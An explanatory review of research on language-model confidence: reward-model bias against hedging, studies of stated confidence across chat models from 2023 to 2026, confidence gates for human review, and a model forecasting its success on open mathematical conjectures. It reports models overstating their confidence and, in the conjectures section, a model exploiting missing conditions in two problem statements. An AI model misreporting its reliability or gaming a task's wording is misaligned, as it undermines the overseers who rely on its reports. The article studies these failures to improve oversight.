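Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how nine models available in 2023, from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, worded their answers. They asked each model 284 MMLU questions with 49 prompts, making 125,244 queries in all. One prompt contained only the question, eight asked for reasoning, and 40 asked the model to express certainty or doubt. Some of those 40 also asked for reasoning. The team then searched the answers for 76 expressions of certainty, such as "I am confident", and 105 of doubt, such as "I'm not sure".

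When the prompt was just the question, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When the prompt also asked the model to express certainty or doubt, 65% did. Across all prompts except the bare question, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt.

Answers worded with certainty were wrong 47% of the time, and those worded with doubt were wrong 68% of the time. The wording gave some indication of whether an answer was right, but a reader who took "I am certain" literally would have been badly misled. The prompts account for some of the confident errors, since eight of them told the model to express certainty regardless of what it knew. Another eight told it to express doubt.

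To find where this tendency came from, Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. They tested base, supervised fine-tuned and RLHF models from the GPT-3 family, and base and chat models from Llama 2. The base and fine-tuned models expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the RLHF models did the reverse. Raising the temperature to its maximum did not restore the expressions of doubt, so the temperature adjustment that corrected token probabilities for Kadavath and colleagues does not correct wording.

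### Preference data and an open reward model

The raters' own choices show only a slight bias against expressions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues examined four public datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Since every pair contains one chosen and one rejected text, raters chose about 47% of the texts that expressed doubt. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against doubt, not in favor of certainty.

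Even this may overstate the bias, because the paired texts differed in content as well as wording. A rater may have rejected a hedged answer because it was vague or wrong.

The reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings. The average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for phrases of certainty and −1.86 for phrases of doubt. Under the loss above, the gap of 5.88 between plain and doubtful wording implies a 99.7% chance that a rater would pick the plain version. The two results are not directly comparable, because doubt may sound stranger in an answer about a capital city than in the texts the raters saw. Still, they suggest that a reward model can exaggerate a small bias before reinforcement learning begins.

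The scores also fit the chat models' behavior. Plain statements score highest, and the models mostly wrote plain statements when prompts didn't ask them to express confidence. When a prompt does ask, answers that express certainty score 2.67 higher than answers that express doubt.

Training on different data can make a reward model favor hedged answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs in which the chosen response was the more hedged one. The rank correlation between the model's preferences and the amount of hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen responses were also longer, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected ones did, so the model could have learned cues other than hedging.

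### Stated confidence before and after preference training

Leng and colleagues tested two pairs of open models, each consisting of a model after supervised fine-tuning and the same model after preference training. The preference training method was PPO for the pair based on Llama 3 8B and DPO for the Tulu 2 7B pair. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

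The fine-tuned models used a fairly wide range of ratings. After PPO or DPO, most ratings were near the top of the scale. Charts for five other datasets, including science questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions, show the same shift.

To look for a cause, Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, a collection of almost 3,000 prompts, each with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10 and appended a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the responses. High ratings were random whole numbers from 7 to 10 and low ratings from 0 to 3. The table gives the results for ArmoRM, a reward model built for PPO training, and for the DPO version of Tulu 2. A DPO model can be used as a reward model because the change in a response's probability during training can be used as its score.

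| Responses compared | Outcome counted | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair, no ratings | Better response wins | 2,737 of 2,968 (92%) | 2,240 of 2,985 (75%) |
| Better one rated low, worse one rated high | Worse response wins | 1,754 of 2,952 (59%) | 1,063 of 2,985 (36%) |
| Better response, rated high and low | High rating wins | 2,884 of 2,973 (97%) | 1,780 of 2,985 (60%) |
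| Worse response, rated high and low | High rating wins | 2,598 of 2,972 (87%) | 1,755 of 2,977 (59%) |

In the last two rows, the responses are identical except for the rating. A reward model that encouraged honest confidence would favor the high rating on good responses and the low rating on bad ones. ArmoRM favored the high rating on both, though by 10 points less on the worse responses. Tulu 2's preference was weaker and hardly depended on the quality of the response.

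Leng and colleagues repeated the experiment on a total of 15 reward models. On the worse responses, the models favored the high rating in 55% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. Without the instruction, the range fell to 39% to 87%, and two of the models no longer favored high ratings. For ArmoRM, the share fell from 87% to 53%. Reward models may have trouble interpreting "Confidence: 2" unless the prompt explains the scale.

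A rejected response can still be correct, however. One that Leng and colleagues print is a sensible description of how to clean a car, with "Confidence: 2" appended. A reward model has no obvious reason to favor the low rating here. The experiment also attached random confidence ratings to text that another model had written without expressing any doubt, so some of the preference for high ratings may be a preference for ratings that match the tone of the text.

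### Newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, taken from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. This avoided the problem of rejected responses that are not wrong. The models included the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used and the leader on RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench. Each answer appeared in a direct form ("The answer is ...") and in a hedged form that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

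A good reward model should rank a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five models broke this order by significantly favoring direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking out right answers also fell by an average of 22.6% when those answers were hedged.

The reward models contained some information about when doubt was appropriate. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging. After they removed it, the models favored direct answers on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and favored hedged answers on the others. This suggests that a general penalty on hedging had masked the more useful information.

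Other 2026 papers treat the bias as a current problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists hedging among the features that can affect a reward model's score regardless of the response's quality, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states that reward models treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* also notes that models can write longer responses when they are unsure, because they hedge and elaborate. A developer who penalizes length could therefore accidentally discourage models from expressing doubt.

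### Does the bias cause the overconfidence?

A reward model that favors confidence could plausibly explain why a language model becomes more confident after training, but another part of the training could be responsible. Leng and colleagues also trained models themselves, which allows a closer check. They applied PPO to fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B and tested the resulting models on six datasets with two styles of prompt.

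Leng and colleagues write that calibration got worse under ordinary PPO, but ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13. Accuracy improved in 21 of the 24, which lowers an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence stays the same.

Estimated average confidence rose in all 24 comparisons, but only from about 94.5% to 95.6% overall. Each estimate is the sum of a model's published accuracy and ECE, which equals its average confidence when the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The models were already very overconfident after supervised fine-tuning, before any reward model had scored their responses.

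Ordinary PPO may have had little effect because its prompts never asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model had few ratings to score. In another run, Leng and colleagues asked for a rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. Average confidence is the estimate just described.

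| Test | Measure | After fine-tuning | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with rating requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | Average confidence | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | Average confidence | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Average confidence | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| | AUROC | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
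| Professional knowledge | Average confidence | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| | AUROC | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Once the reward model regularly scored confidence ratings, Llama gave almost every answer the maximum rating, and its already weak ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones nearly disappeared. No threshold on these ratings could have usefully determined which answers to escalate to humans. Mistral-7B changed less. Its average confidence on CommonsenseQA rose from 94% to 95% after ordinary PPO and to 96% after PPO with rating requests. Leng and colleagues had trained Mistral with a stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate, both of which would limit the effect.

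The closest thing to a controlled test replaced only the reward model. The replacement, part of a method called PPO-M, had been trained to favor high stated confidence on chosen responses and low stated confidence on rejected ones. With the same prompts, language models trained with it had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than those trained with the original reward model in all 24 comparisons. How a reward model scores stated confidence therefore affects the confidence that a language model learns to state.

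The comparison doesn't show how much of ordinary overconfidence comes from the bias, because the replacement taught better calibration instead of ignoring the confidence ratings. A stricter test would need a neutral reward, with software removing the confidence statement before the reward model sees the response. Researchers would train several copies of one fine-tuned model with the neutral reward and several with the ordinary one. Because training also changes which answers a model gives, they would then ask all the copies to rate their confidence in the same fixed set of answers. The difference between the two groups' ratings would measure the effect of the bias.

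To trace the bias back to people, researchers would need a separate experiment that shows raters right and wrong answers with hedges added or removed at random. They would also need to repeat the training experiment on larger models. Leng and colleagues trained language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 20,000 prompts, far below the scale of a commercial assistant. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If the checking program looks only at the final answer, it gives the same reward whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence.

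## Stated confidence in chat models, from 2023 to 2026

Companies that sell access to chat models often hide token probabilities, and preference training distorts these probabilities anyway. Asking the model to state its confidence became popular after *Just Ask for Calibration* found in 2023 that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities.

### Two findings from 2023

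The experiment covered five chat models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. They answered 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. The researchers sampled ten answers per question and used the share of the most common one to estimate the probability a model gave to its answer. They compared this share with the model's stated confidence. They used one prompt to get a single guess and its probability, and another to get four guesses, each with its own probability. They counted the most probable of the four as the answer. The table shows the ECE for three of the models.

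| Model | Source of confidence | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| | Stated, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| | Stated, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | Ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| | Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| | Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | Ten samples | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
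| | Stated, one guess | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 |
| | Stated, four guesses | 0.075 | 0.151 | 0.372 |

Stated confidence often halved the ECE, but much of the gain depended on the prompt. With one guess, the ECE of the two GPT models fell by half or more only on trivia. Asking for four guesses helped far more on the other two sets. The researchers took this idea from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking for the probability in a follow-up turn raised GPT-3.5's ECE on trivia from 0.068 to 0.131. This fits the later finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models state higher confidence in answers that appear in their own turn.

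Better calibration did not always improve the ranking of answers by confidence. The researchers also measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which is higher when the most confident answers are more often right. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the area was 0.950 when confidence was estimated from ten samples and 0.937 when the model stated its confidence in a single guess, although the second method had reduced the ECE by two thirds. On questions about misconceptions, the area rose from 0.462 to 0.622.

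A month later, Xiong and colleagues released *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, a broader study of ways to elicit confidence from models whose internals are hidden. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, its main finding was that models are often overconfident, though more capable models tend to be less so.

The two findings are compatible because they use different standards. *Just Ask for Calibration* compared stated confidence with another estimate, whereas overconfidence is measured against the actual success rate. On questions about misconceptions, GPT-4's stated confidence could be better than an estimate based on its sampled answers and still miss the success rate by 35 points. The favorable result also came from short factual answers, and *Just Ask for Calibration* left open whether it would hold for reasoning. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the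 results explain how asking for confidence became common but are weak evidence about current models.

### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that developers could not train on them. A quarter were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter required precise arithmetic, and another asked for specific words from well-known books. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. One human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and a minute per question.

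The last column of the table gives the Brier score, $a(1-a)$, that each participant would have received by stating its overall accuracy, $a$, as its confidence every time.

| Participant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
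| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The bottom five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% would also score worse than that, at 0.220, so the last column is a fairer standard. By this standard, stated confidence improved the scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by repeating a single number.

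Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Its stated probabilities covered the whole range, and answers with higher probabilities were right more often. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were mostly either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and had little relation to whether its answers were right. Both models had gone through post-training, so post-training does not necessarily cause overconfidence or make stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

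### Changes between model generations

Within each Anthropic model family, newer releases had lower (better) Brier scores. Claude Sonnet's score fell from 0.251 (version 4) to 0.183 (4.5) and 0.145 (4.6), and Claude Opus's from 0.191 (4.1) to 0.149 (4.5) and 0.103 (4.6). Higher accuracy explains part of this improvement, but Sonnet 4.6 scored better than Sonnet 4.5 despite being slightly less accurate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, however, scored much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

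Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, saw a similar change within a few weeks. They showed 198 portraits to 14 models in June 2026 and to five newly released models about four weeks later. The models judged whether each portrait was a real photograph or AI-made and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

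Eleven of the 14 June models were overconfident. The most overconfident, Llama 4 Maverick, had an average stated confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. In the July group, GPT-5.6 Luna overstated its accuracy the most, by 3.3 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 understated its accuracy by 5.7 points.

The 0.1 figure is slightly low because Kim and colleagues gave real and AI-made portraits equal weight when they computed accuracy, although two thirds of the portraits were AI-made. With every portrait weighted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 90.9% (180 of 198), which would put the gap at about two points. The June group also contained several cheap or older models, so release date is not the only difference between the groups.

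Discrimination improved too. For most June models, average confidence on right and wrong answers differed by less than two points. The difference was 8.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.3 for Claude Fable 5 and 12.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna discriminated better than Sol even though its average confidence was further from its accuracy.

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in models that grade text. The usual advice had been to prefer token probabilities, partly because stated scores cluster on a few round numbers and so do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. Hsiao used a prompt that told the model it had been overconfident and asked it to argue for both verdicts before choosing one. On factual checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error fell from 8.9% under a standard prompt to 3.8% under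 this one.

With this prompt, stated confidence from the GPT-5 generation also held up better than token-based scores on subjective criteria, such as whether a summary covers the relevant content. Older models lost accuracy when Hsiao used the same prompt. The comparison with token probabilities covers only four GPT models, because Anthropic has never offered these probabilities and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two methods also used different prompts, so the extra instructions may explain part of stated confidence's advantage.

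RLHF models are therefore no longer always overconfident. The reason is less clear. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) that developers increasingly reward models for assessing themselves accurately. RLHF may still push confidence up while other training pushes it down, and tests of finished models can't separate the two effects.

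### The same models on different tasks

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol badly overconfident on financial documents, although the model had looked nearly perfect on portraits. Models had tools to search a synthetic collection of credit memos, committee minutes and similar files. They answered 41 questions three times each, first with only the relevant documents in the folder and then with the whole collection. Sánchez also gave most of the models an easier quiz about reading charts.

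Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave models a very different task. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered an exam question about happiness, and the models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The table combines results from these studies and the portrait study for two of the models tested in all of them.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: average confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Claude Fable 5: average confidence | Claude Fable 5: right |
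|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 98% | 97% | 89% | 97% |
| Judging portraits | 93% | 93% | 83% | 89% |
| Matching texts to writers | 64% | 63% | 67% | 94% |
| Financial questions, relevant files only | 98% | 83% | 92% | 89% |
| Financial questions, whole collection | 98% | 79% | 88% | 78% |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on both charts and financial questions. It was well calibrated on charts because they were easy enough for it to be right roughly that often, but it was right on only about 80% of the financial questions. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident on three of the tasks and somewhat overconfident on the financial questions, especially when it had to search the whole collection.

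The gaps on the financial questions may be too large because the grading program rejected some right answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A version that accepted more forms changed 46 answers across the six models from wrong to right. Lee also cites Kaddour and colleagues, who found overconfidence in agents carrying out multi-step tasks, so the direction of Sánchez's result is not unusual.

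On the matching task, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within about one point of its accuracy, but its confidence had almost no correlation with whether it was right (−0.015). It resembles Model A from the first section, whose average confidence is correct but doesn't help in choosing what to escalate. This weakness also depends on the task. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol on open mathematical conjectures and found an AUROC of 0.714.

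Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong, with correlations between confidence and correctness of −0.14, −0.21 and −0.27. Lee points out that, for these models, a gate that sent low-confidence answers to people would tend to escalate correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones. DeepSeek V4 stated 88% confidence on average but was right 23% of the time, with a correlation near zero. Claude Fable 5 was the only one of the six models whose confidence rose with correctness, with a correlation of just 0.12.

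These correlations come from only three texts, which Lee chose because they contradict stereotypes. The 17-year-old's answer is the most formal, and the 45-year-old's is a casual remark about hockey tickets. A single misleading text can make a model confident and wrong in hundreds of sessions. The results show that stated confidence can fail completely on a task, but not how common such tasks are.

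### Naming the author of a text

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested newer models on a harder authorship task. The models read one text, without web access or a list of candidates, and had to name the person who wrote it and state their confidence. The public test set consisted of recent peer reviews, research papers, stories and Reddit comments.

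Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident on average, stating 17% confidence but getting 27% of its answers right. Its stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones very well. It stated 25% or more on a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were right. These figures imply that this quarter contained about 80% of its right answers, and that only about 7% of its remaining answers were right.

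A company using a 90% threshold here would escalate nearly everything and conclude that the model was useless. With a 25% threshold, it would accept a quarter of the answers, and 13% of those would be wrong. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does, and wrongly naming someone as the author of an anonymous review could be quite harmful.

Other models made confident mistakes more often than Fable 5.2, which gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers. The rate was 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek stated the highest average confidence but did very poorly on every kind of text. It named the right reviewer for 5.4% of a separate set of confidential conference reviews from 2020, compared with 55.4% for Fable 5.2.

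### What a 90% threshold lets through

Ibrahim and Zaki applied the same threshold to 19 chat models that labeled texts for social science research, for example by political ideology, politeness or type of figurative language. Each figure in the table is the median over 15 labeling tasks. The last column is the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, the same kind of measure that *Just Ask for Calibration* used.

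| Model | ECE | Share of answers at 90% or more | Accuracy of those answers | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% | 0.796 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% | 0.783 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% | 0.766 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% | 0.795 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% | 0.759 |
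| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% | 0.708 |

The same 90% threshold is strict for the Claude models and lenient for the others. With Claude Fable 5.1, people would review about four fifths of the labels. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they would review about one seventh, and a third of the labels accepted without review would be wrong. The areas under the curve differ much less than the ECEs. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the largest area despite its poor calibration, so a higher threshold might make its confidence about as useful as Claude's. However, the area also rises with a model's overall accuracy, so it doesn't measure discrimination alone.

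Ibrahim and Zaki ran the OpenAI and Gemini models at low reasoning effort, which may have worsened those models' results. The labels used to judge the answers are also less reliable than the correct answers to arithmetic problems, because trained people often disagree about such texts.

On Sánchez's financial questions, with only the relevant files in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers, so the same threshold would have accepted all 21 of its errors. Claude Fable 5 stated less than 90% on 26 answers, including 8 of its 13 errors, so reviewing about a fifth of its answers would have caught more than half of its mistakes.

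With the whole collection in the folder, the gate would have caught 4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26 errors. Claude Fable 5 stated a confidence for 118 answers, 23 of which were wrong. The gate would have sent 37 of the 118 to people for review, including 14 of the 23 errors. Raising the threshold to 99% might have helped with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only if its stated confidence, which stayed within a narrow range, was lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

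A confidence threshold that works on one task may not work on another, even for a model built to give reliable probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe trained to choose from a fixed set of labels and return a probability for each. Its ECE was 0.063 when it identified features of Indian English and 0.538 when it rated empathy in peer-support conversations. Jev reported at least 90% confidence on 78% of the empathy items, but only 38% of those answers were right. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend that researchers hand-label a small sample for each new concept before trusting any threshold.

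## One hundred open conjectures and the model that chose them

People can also ask a model, before it starts a task, how likely it is to succeed. An organization might then let the model work alone on tasks where its stated chance of success is high and give the rest to people. Khaitan and colleagues tested such forecasts on unsolved mathematical problems, where success is rare and a computer can check it.

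They used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes Sol as the company's flagship model and ultra as its highest-capability setting, which by default coordinates four agents working in parallel.

Khaitan and colleagues asked the model to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study shapes such as soap films and vibrating drums. The model was to include only conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. Half had to be little known and half somewhat known, so that the model couldn't pick only obscure, easy problems. It produced the list on August 12, 2026, with a probability of success for each problem. It then worked on all 100 until September 1, searching the literature, running calculations and using separate copies of itself as reviewers.

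### From 100 problems to 87

The main analysis leaves out 13 problems. Eight of these had already been solved when the model made its forecasts. The list correctly marked three of these eight as solved, with a probability of 99% each, and wrongly described the other five as open. Three more did not state a clear true-or-false question.

The last two left out a condition that the original problem needed, and the model took advantage of the gap. One concerned functions $f$ of two variables that satisfy

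$$\sum_{i,j} f^{ij}\, w_{ij} = 0, \qquad w = (\det D^2 f)^a$$

where $D^2 f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, $f^{ij}$ are the entries of its inverse, and $w_{ij}$ are the second derivatives of $w$. As written, the conjecture was that under certain conditions $f$ must be quadratic whenever $a$ lies outside the range from $-2/3$ to $-1/3$. That includes $a = 0$, for which $w$ equals 1 everywhere and its derivatives vanish. The equation then places no restriction on $f$, so $f = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2) + x^4$ is a counterexample. The model had answered the question on the page, but mathematicians had wanted to know about other values of $a$.

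These exclusions barely affect the main findings. With all 100 problems included, the model has 13 successes instead of 9, and its average forecast is 62.4% instead of 61.7%.

### How Lean settled the outcomes

Every solution that counts has a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing computer-checkable proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small part of Lean's code, the kernel, uses basic axioms of logic to check that a proof has no gaps. The kernel accepted proofs for 13 of the 100 problems, totaling about 13,000 lines of code. The main analysis counts nine of these problems as successes. Of the other four, two already had solutions and two are the problems with missing conditions.

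A Lean proof establishes a formal statement, which may differ from the conjecture it is supposed to express. To check, Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the source. The comparison exposed errors in two earlier drafts, which the team corrected. Lean's mathematical library lacks much of geometric analysis, so many of the proofs assume some results. For example, one proof that certain magnetic constants are always positive assumes two classical inequalities and a compactness lemma, and derives the rest.

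Of the 78 problems the model did not solve, it made partial progress on 75 without claiming a solution. People solved the remaining three after the forecast date, and these count as failures for the model.

### Forecasts and results

On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of solving each of the 87 problems. Its probabilities add up to about 54 expected solutions, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. The table groups the problems by stated probability.

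| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every band, and its ECE was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Always stating the actual success rate of 10.3% would have scored 0.093. The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714.

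The gap between forecast and success rate is much larger than GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of 15 to 19 points on the financial questions Sánchez used. Mathematics itself doesn't seem to be the cause, since ffrench-Constant and colleagues found nearly all their models accurate and well calibrated on exact calculations. Those calculations follow a known procedure, but nobody knows in advance whether an approach to an open conjecture will work.

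A success rate near one in ten would have been a plausible forecast. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the results OpenAI released in October 2026 from a later model. That model had results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%, and 63% of those results were full solutions. However, the rate depends heavily on the choice of problems, and an earlier OpenAI announcement reported 45%.

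Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction for a proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from a simpler statement, which still needs to be proved. The model's highest forecast among the 87 problems, 90%, was for finding the exact index of a certain minimal hypersurface, a higher-dimensional relative of a soap film. It reduced the problem to a set of inequalities but could not prove them. On another problem, with a forecast of 85%, it showed only that the answer depended on the signs of two explicit quantities.

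The model also failed to solve the pentagon and hexagon cases of a conjecture that George Pólya and Gábor Szegő made about 70 years ago. The conjecture implies that, among all drums with $n$ straight sides and the same area, the regular polygon has the lowest note. According to *On the polygonal Faber-Krahn inequality* (2024), mathematicians had proved this only for triangles and quadrilaterals. That paper reduced each further case to a finite number of computations, and for five to eight sides it confirmed that the regular polygon has a lower note than all shapes close to it. The remaining work may therefore have looked routine. The model gave itself an 85% chance of solving the pentagon case and an 80% chance of solving the hexagon case.

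The instructions may also have inflated the forecasts. The model had to list 100 problems, each with a forecast of at least 50%, and 20 of the 87 problems got exactly 50%. A model that could find only 60 suitable problems might have raised its forecasts for the other 40 to meet the requirement. Such inflation can't easily explain the failures at 80% and above, where the forecasts were well above the minimum.

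### A gate at 80%

Suppose someone used these forecasts as a confidence gate, trusting the model with any problem that had a stated chance of at least 80% of being solved and sending the rest to mathematicians. The gate would accept nine problems (the bottom two rows of the table). The model solved three of them, so two thirds of the trusted cases would fail. The model also solved six other problems, which the gate would have sent to mathematicians.

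The full list of forecasts shows what happens at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Problems accepted | Solved | Failure rate among accepted | Solved problems below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87 | 9 | 90% | 0 |
| 60% | 45 | 7 | 84% | 2 |
| 70% | 26 | 6 | 77% | 3 |
| 75% | 17 | 4 | 76% | 5 |
| 80% | 9 | 3 | 67% | 6 |
| 85% | 5 | 2 | 60% | 7 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 100% | 9 |

No confidence threshold brings the failure rate below 60%. Recalibrating the forecasts would make this obvious, because forecasts of 80% and above would drop to about 33%, and nobody would trust the model with those problems unsupervised. But recalibration wouldn't improve the set of accepted problems.

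The gate fails largely because successes are so rare. Before anyone looks at the forecasts, the odds of success are 9 to 78. A forecast of 80% or more went to three of the nine solved problems and six of the 78 unsolved ones, so it was 4.33 times as common among the solved ones. Multiplying the two gives the odds of success above the threshold:

$$\frac{9}{78} \times \frac{3/9}{6/78} = 0.115 \times 4.33 = 0.5$$

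Odds of 0.5 mean one success for every two failures. If the model had solved 80% of the problems, the starting odds would have been 4, and the same factor of 4.33 would have raised them to 17.3, a success rate of 95%. A forecast that discriminates moderately well can therefore work as a useful gate on tasks the model usually completes and be nearly useless on tasks the model usually fails. To reach a 90% success rate on these conjectures, high forecasts would have had to be 78 times as common among solved problems as among unsolved ones.

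### Deciding what to try first

Khaitan and colleagues recommend using the forecasts instead to decide which problems to try first. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%). Someone with enough computing time for only 17 attempts would get four solutions by choosing the first group, compared with about two on average by choosing at random.

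Ranking works here because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Deciding whether to skip review requires accurate probabilities, and the forecasts were off by about 50 percentage points.

Mistakes also do less harm in this use. A failed attempt at a conjecture wastes computing time, and Lean will reject a false proof whatever the model forecast. An approved expense claim usually gets no such check.

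The model's claims about its results were much more reliable than its forecasts. It answered 11 of the 92 problems that were open when it made the forecasts. Nine of the answers solved the intended problem, and the other two solved the problem as written. A gate applied after the attempt could therefore use much better information than the forecast, although Khaitan and colleagues do not report how many proposed solutions the model's internal reviewers rejected.

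### How much the ranking proves

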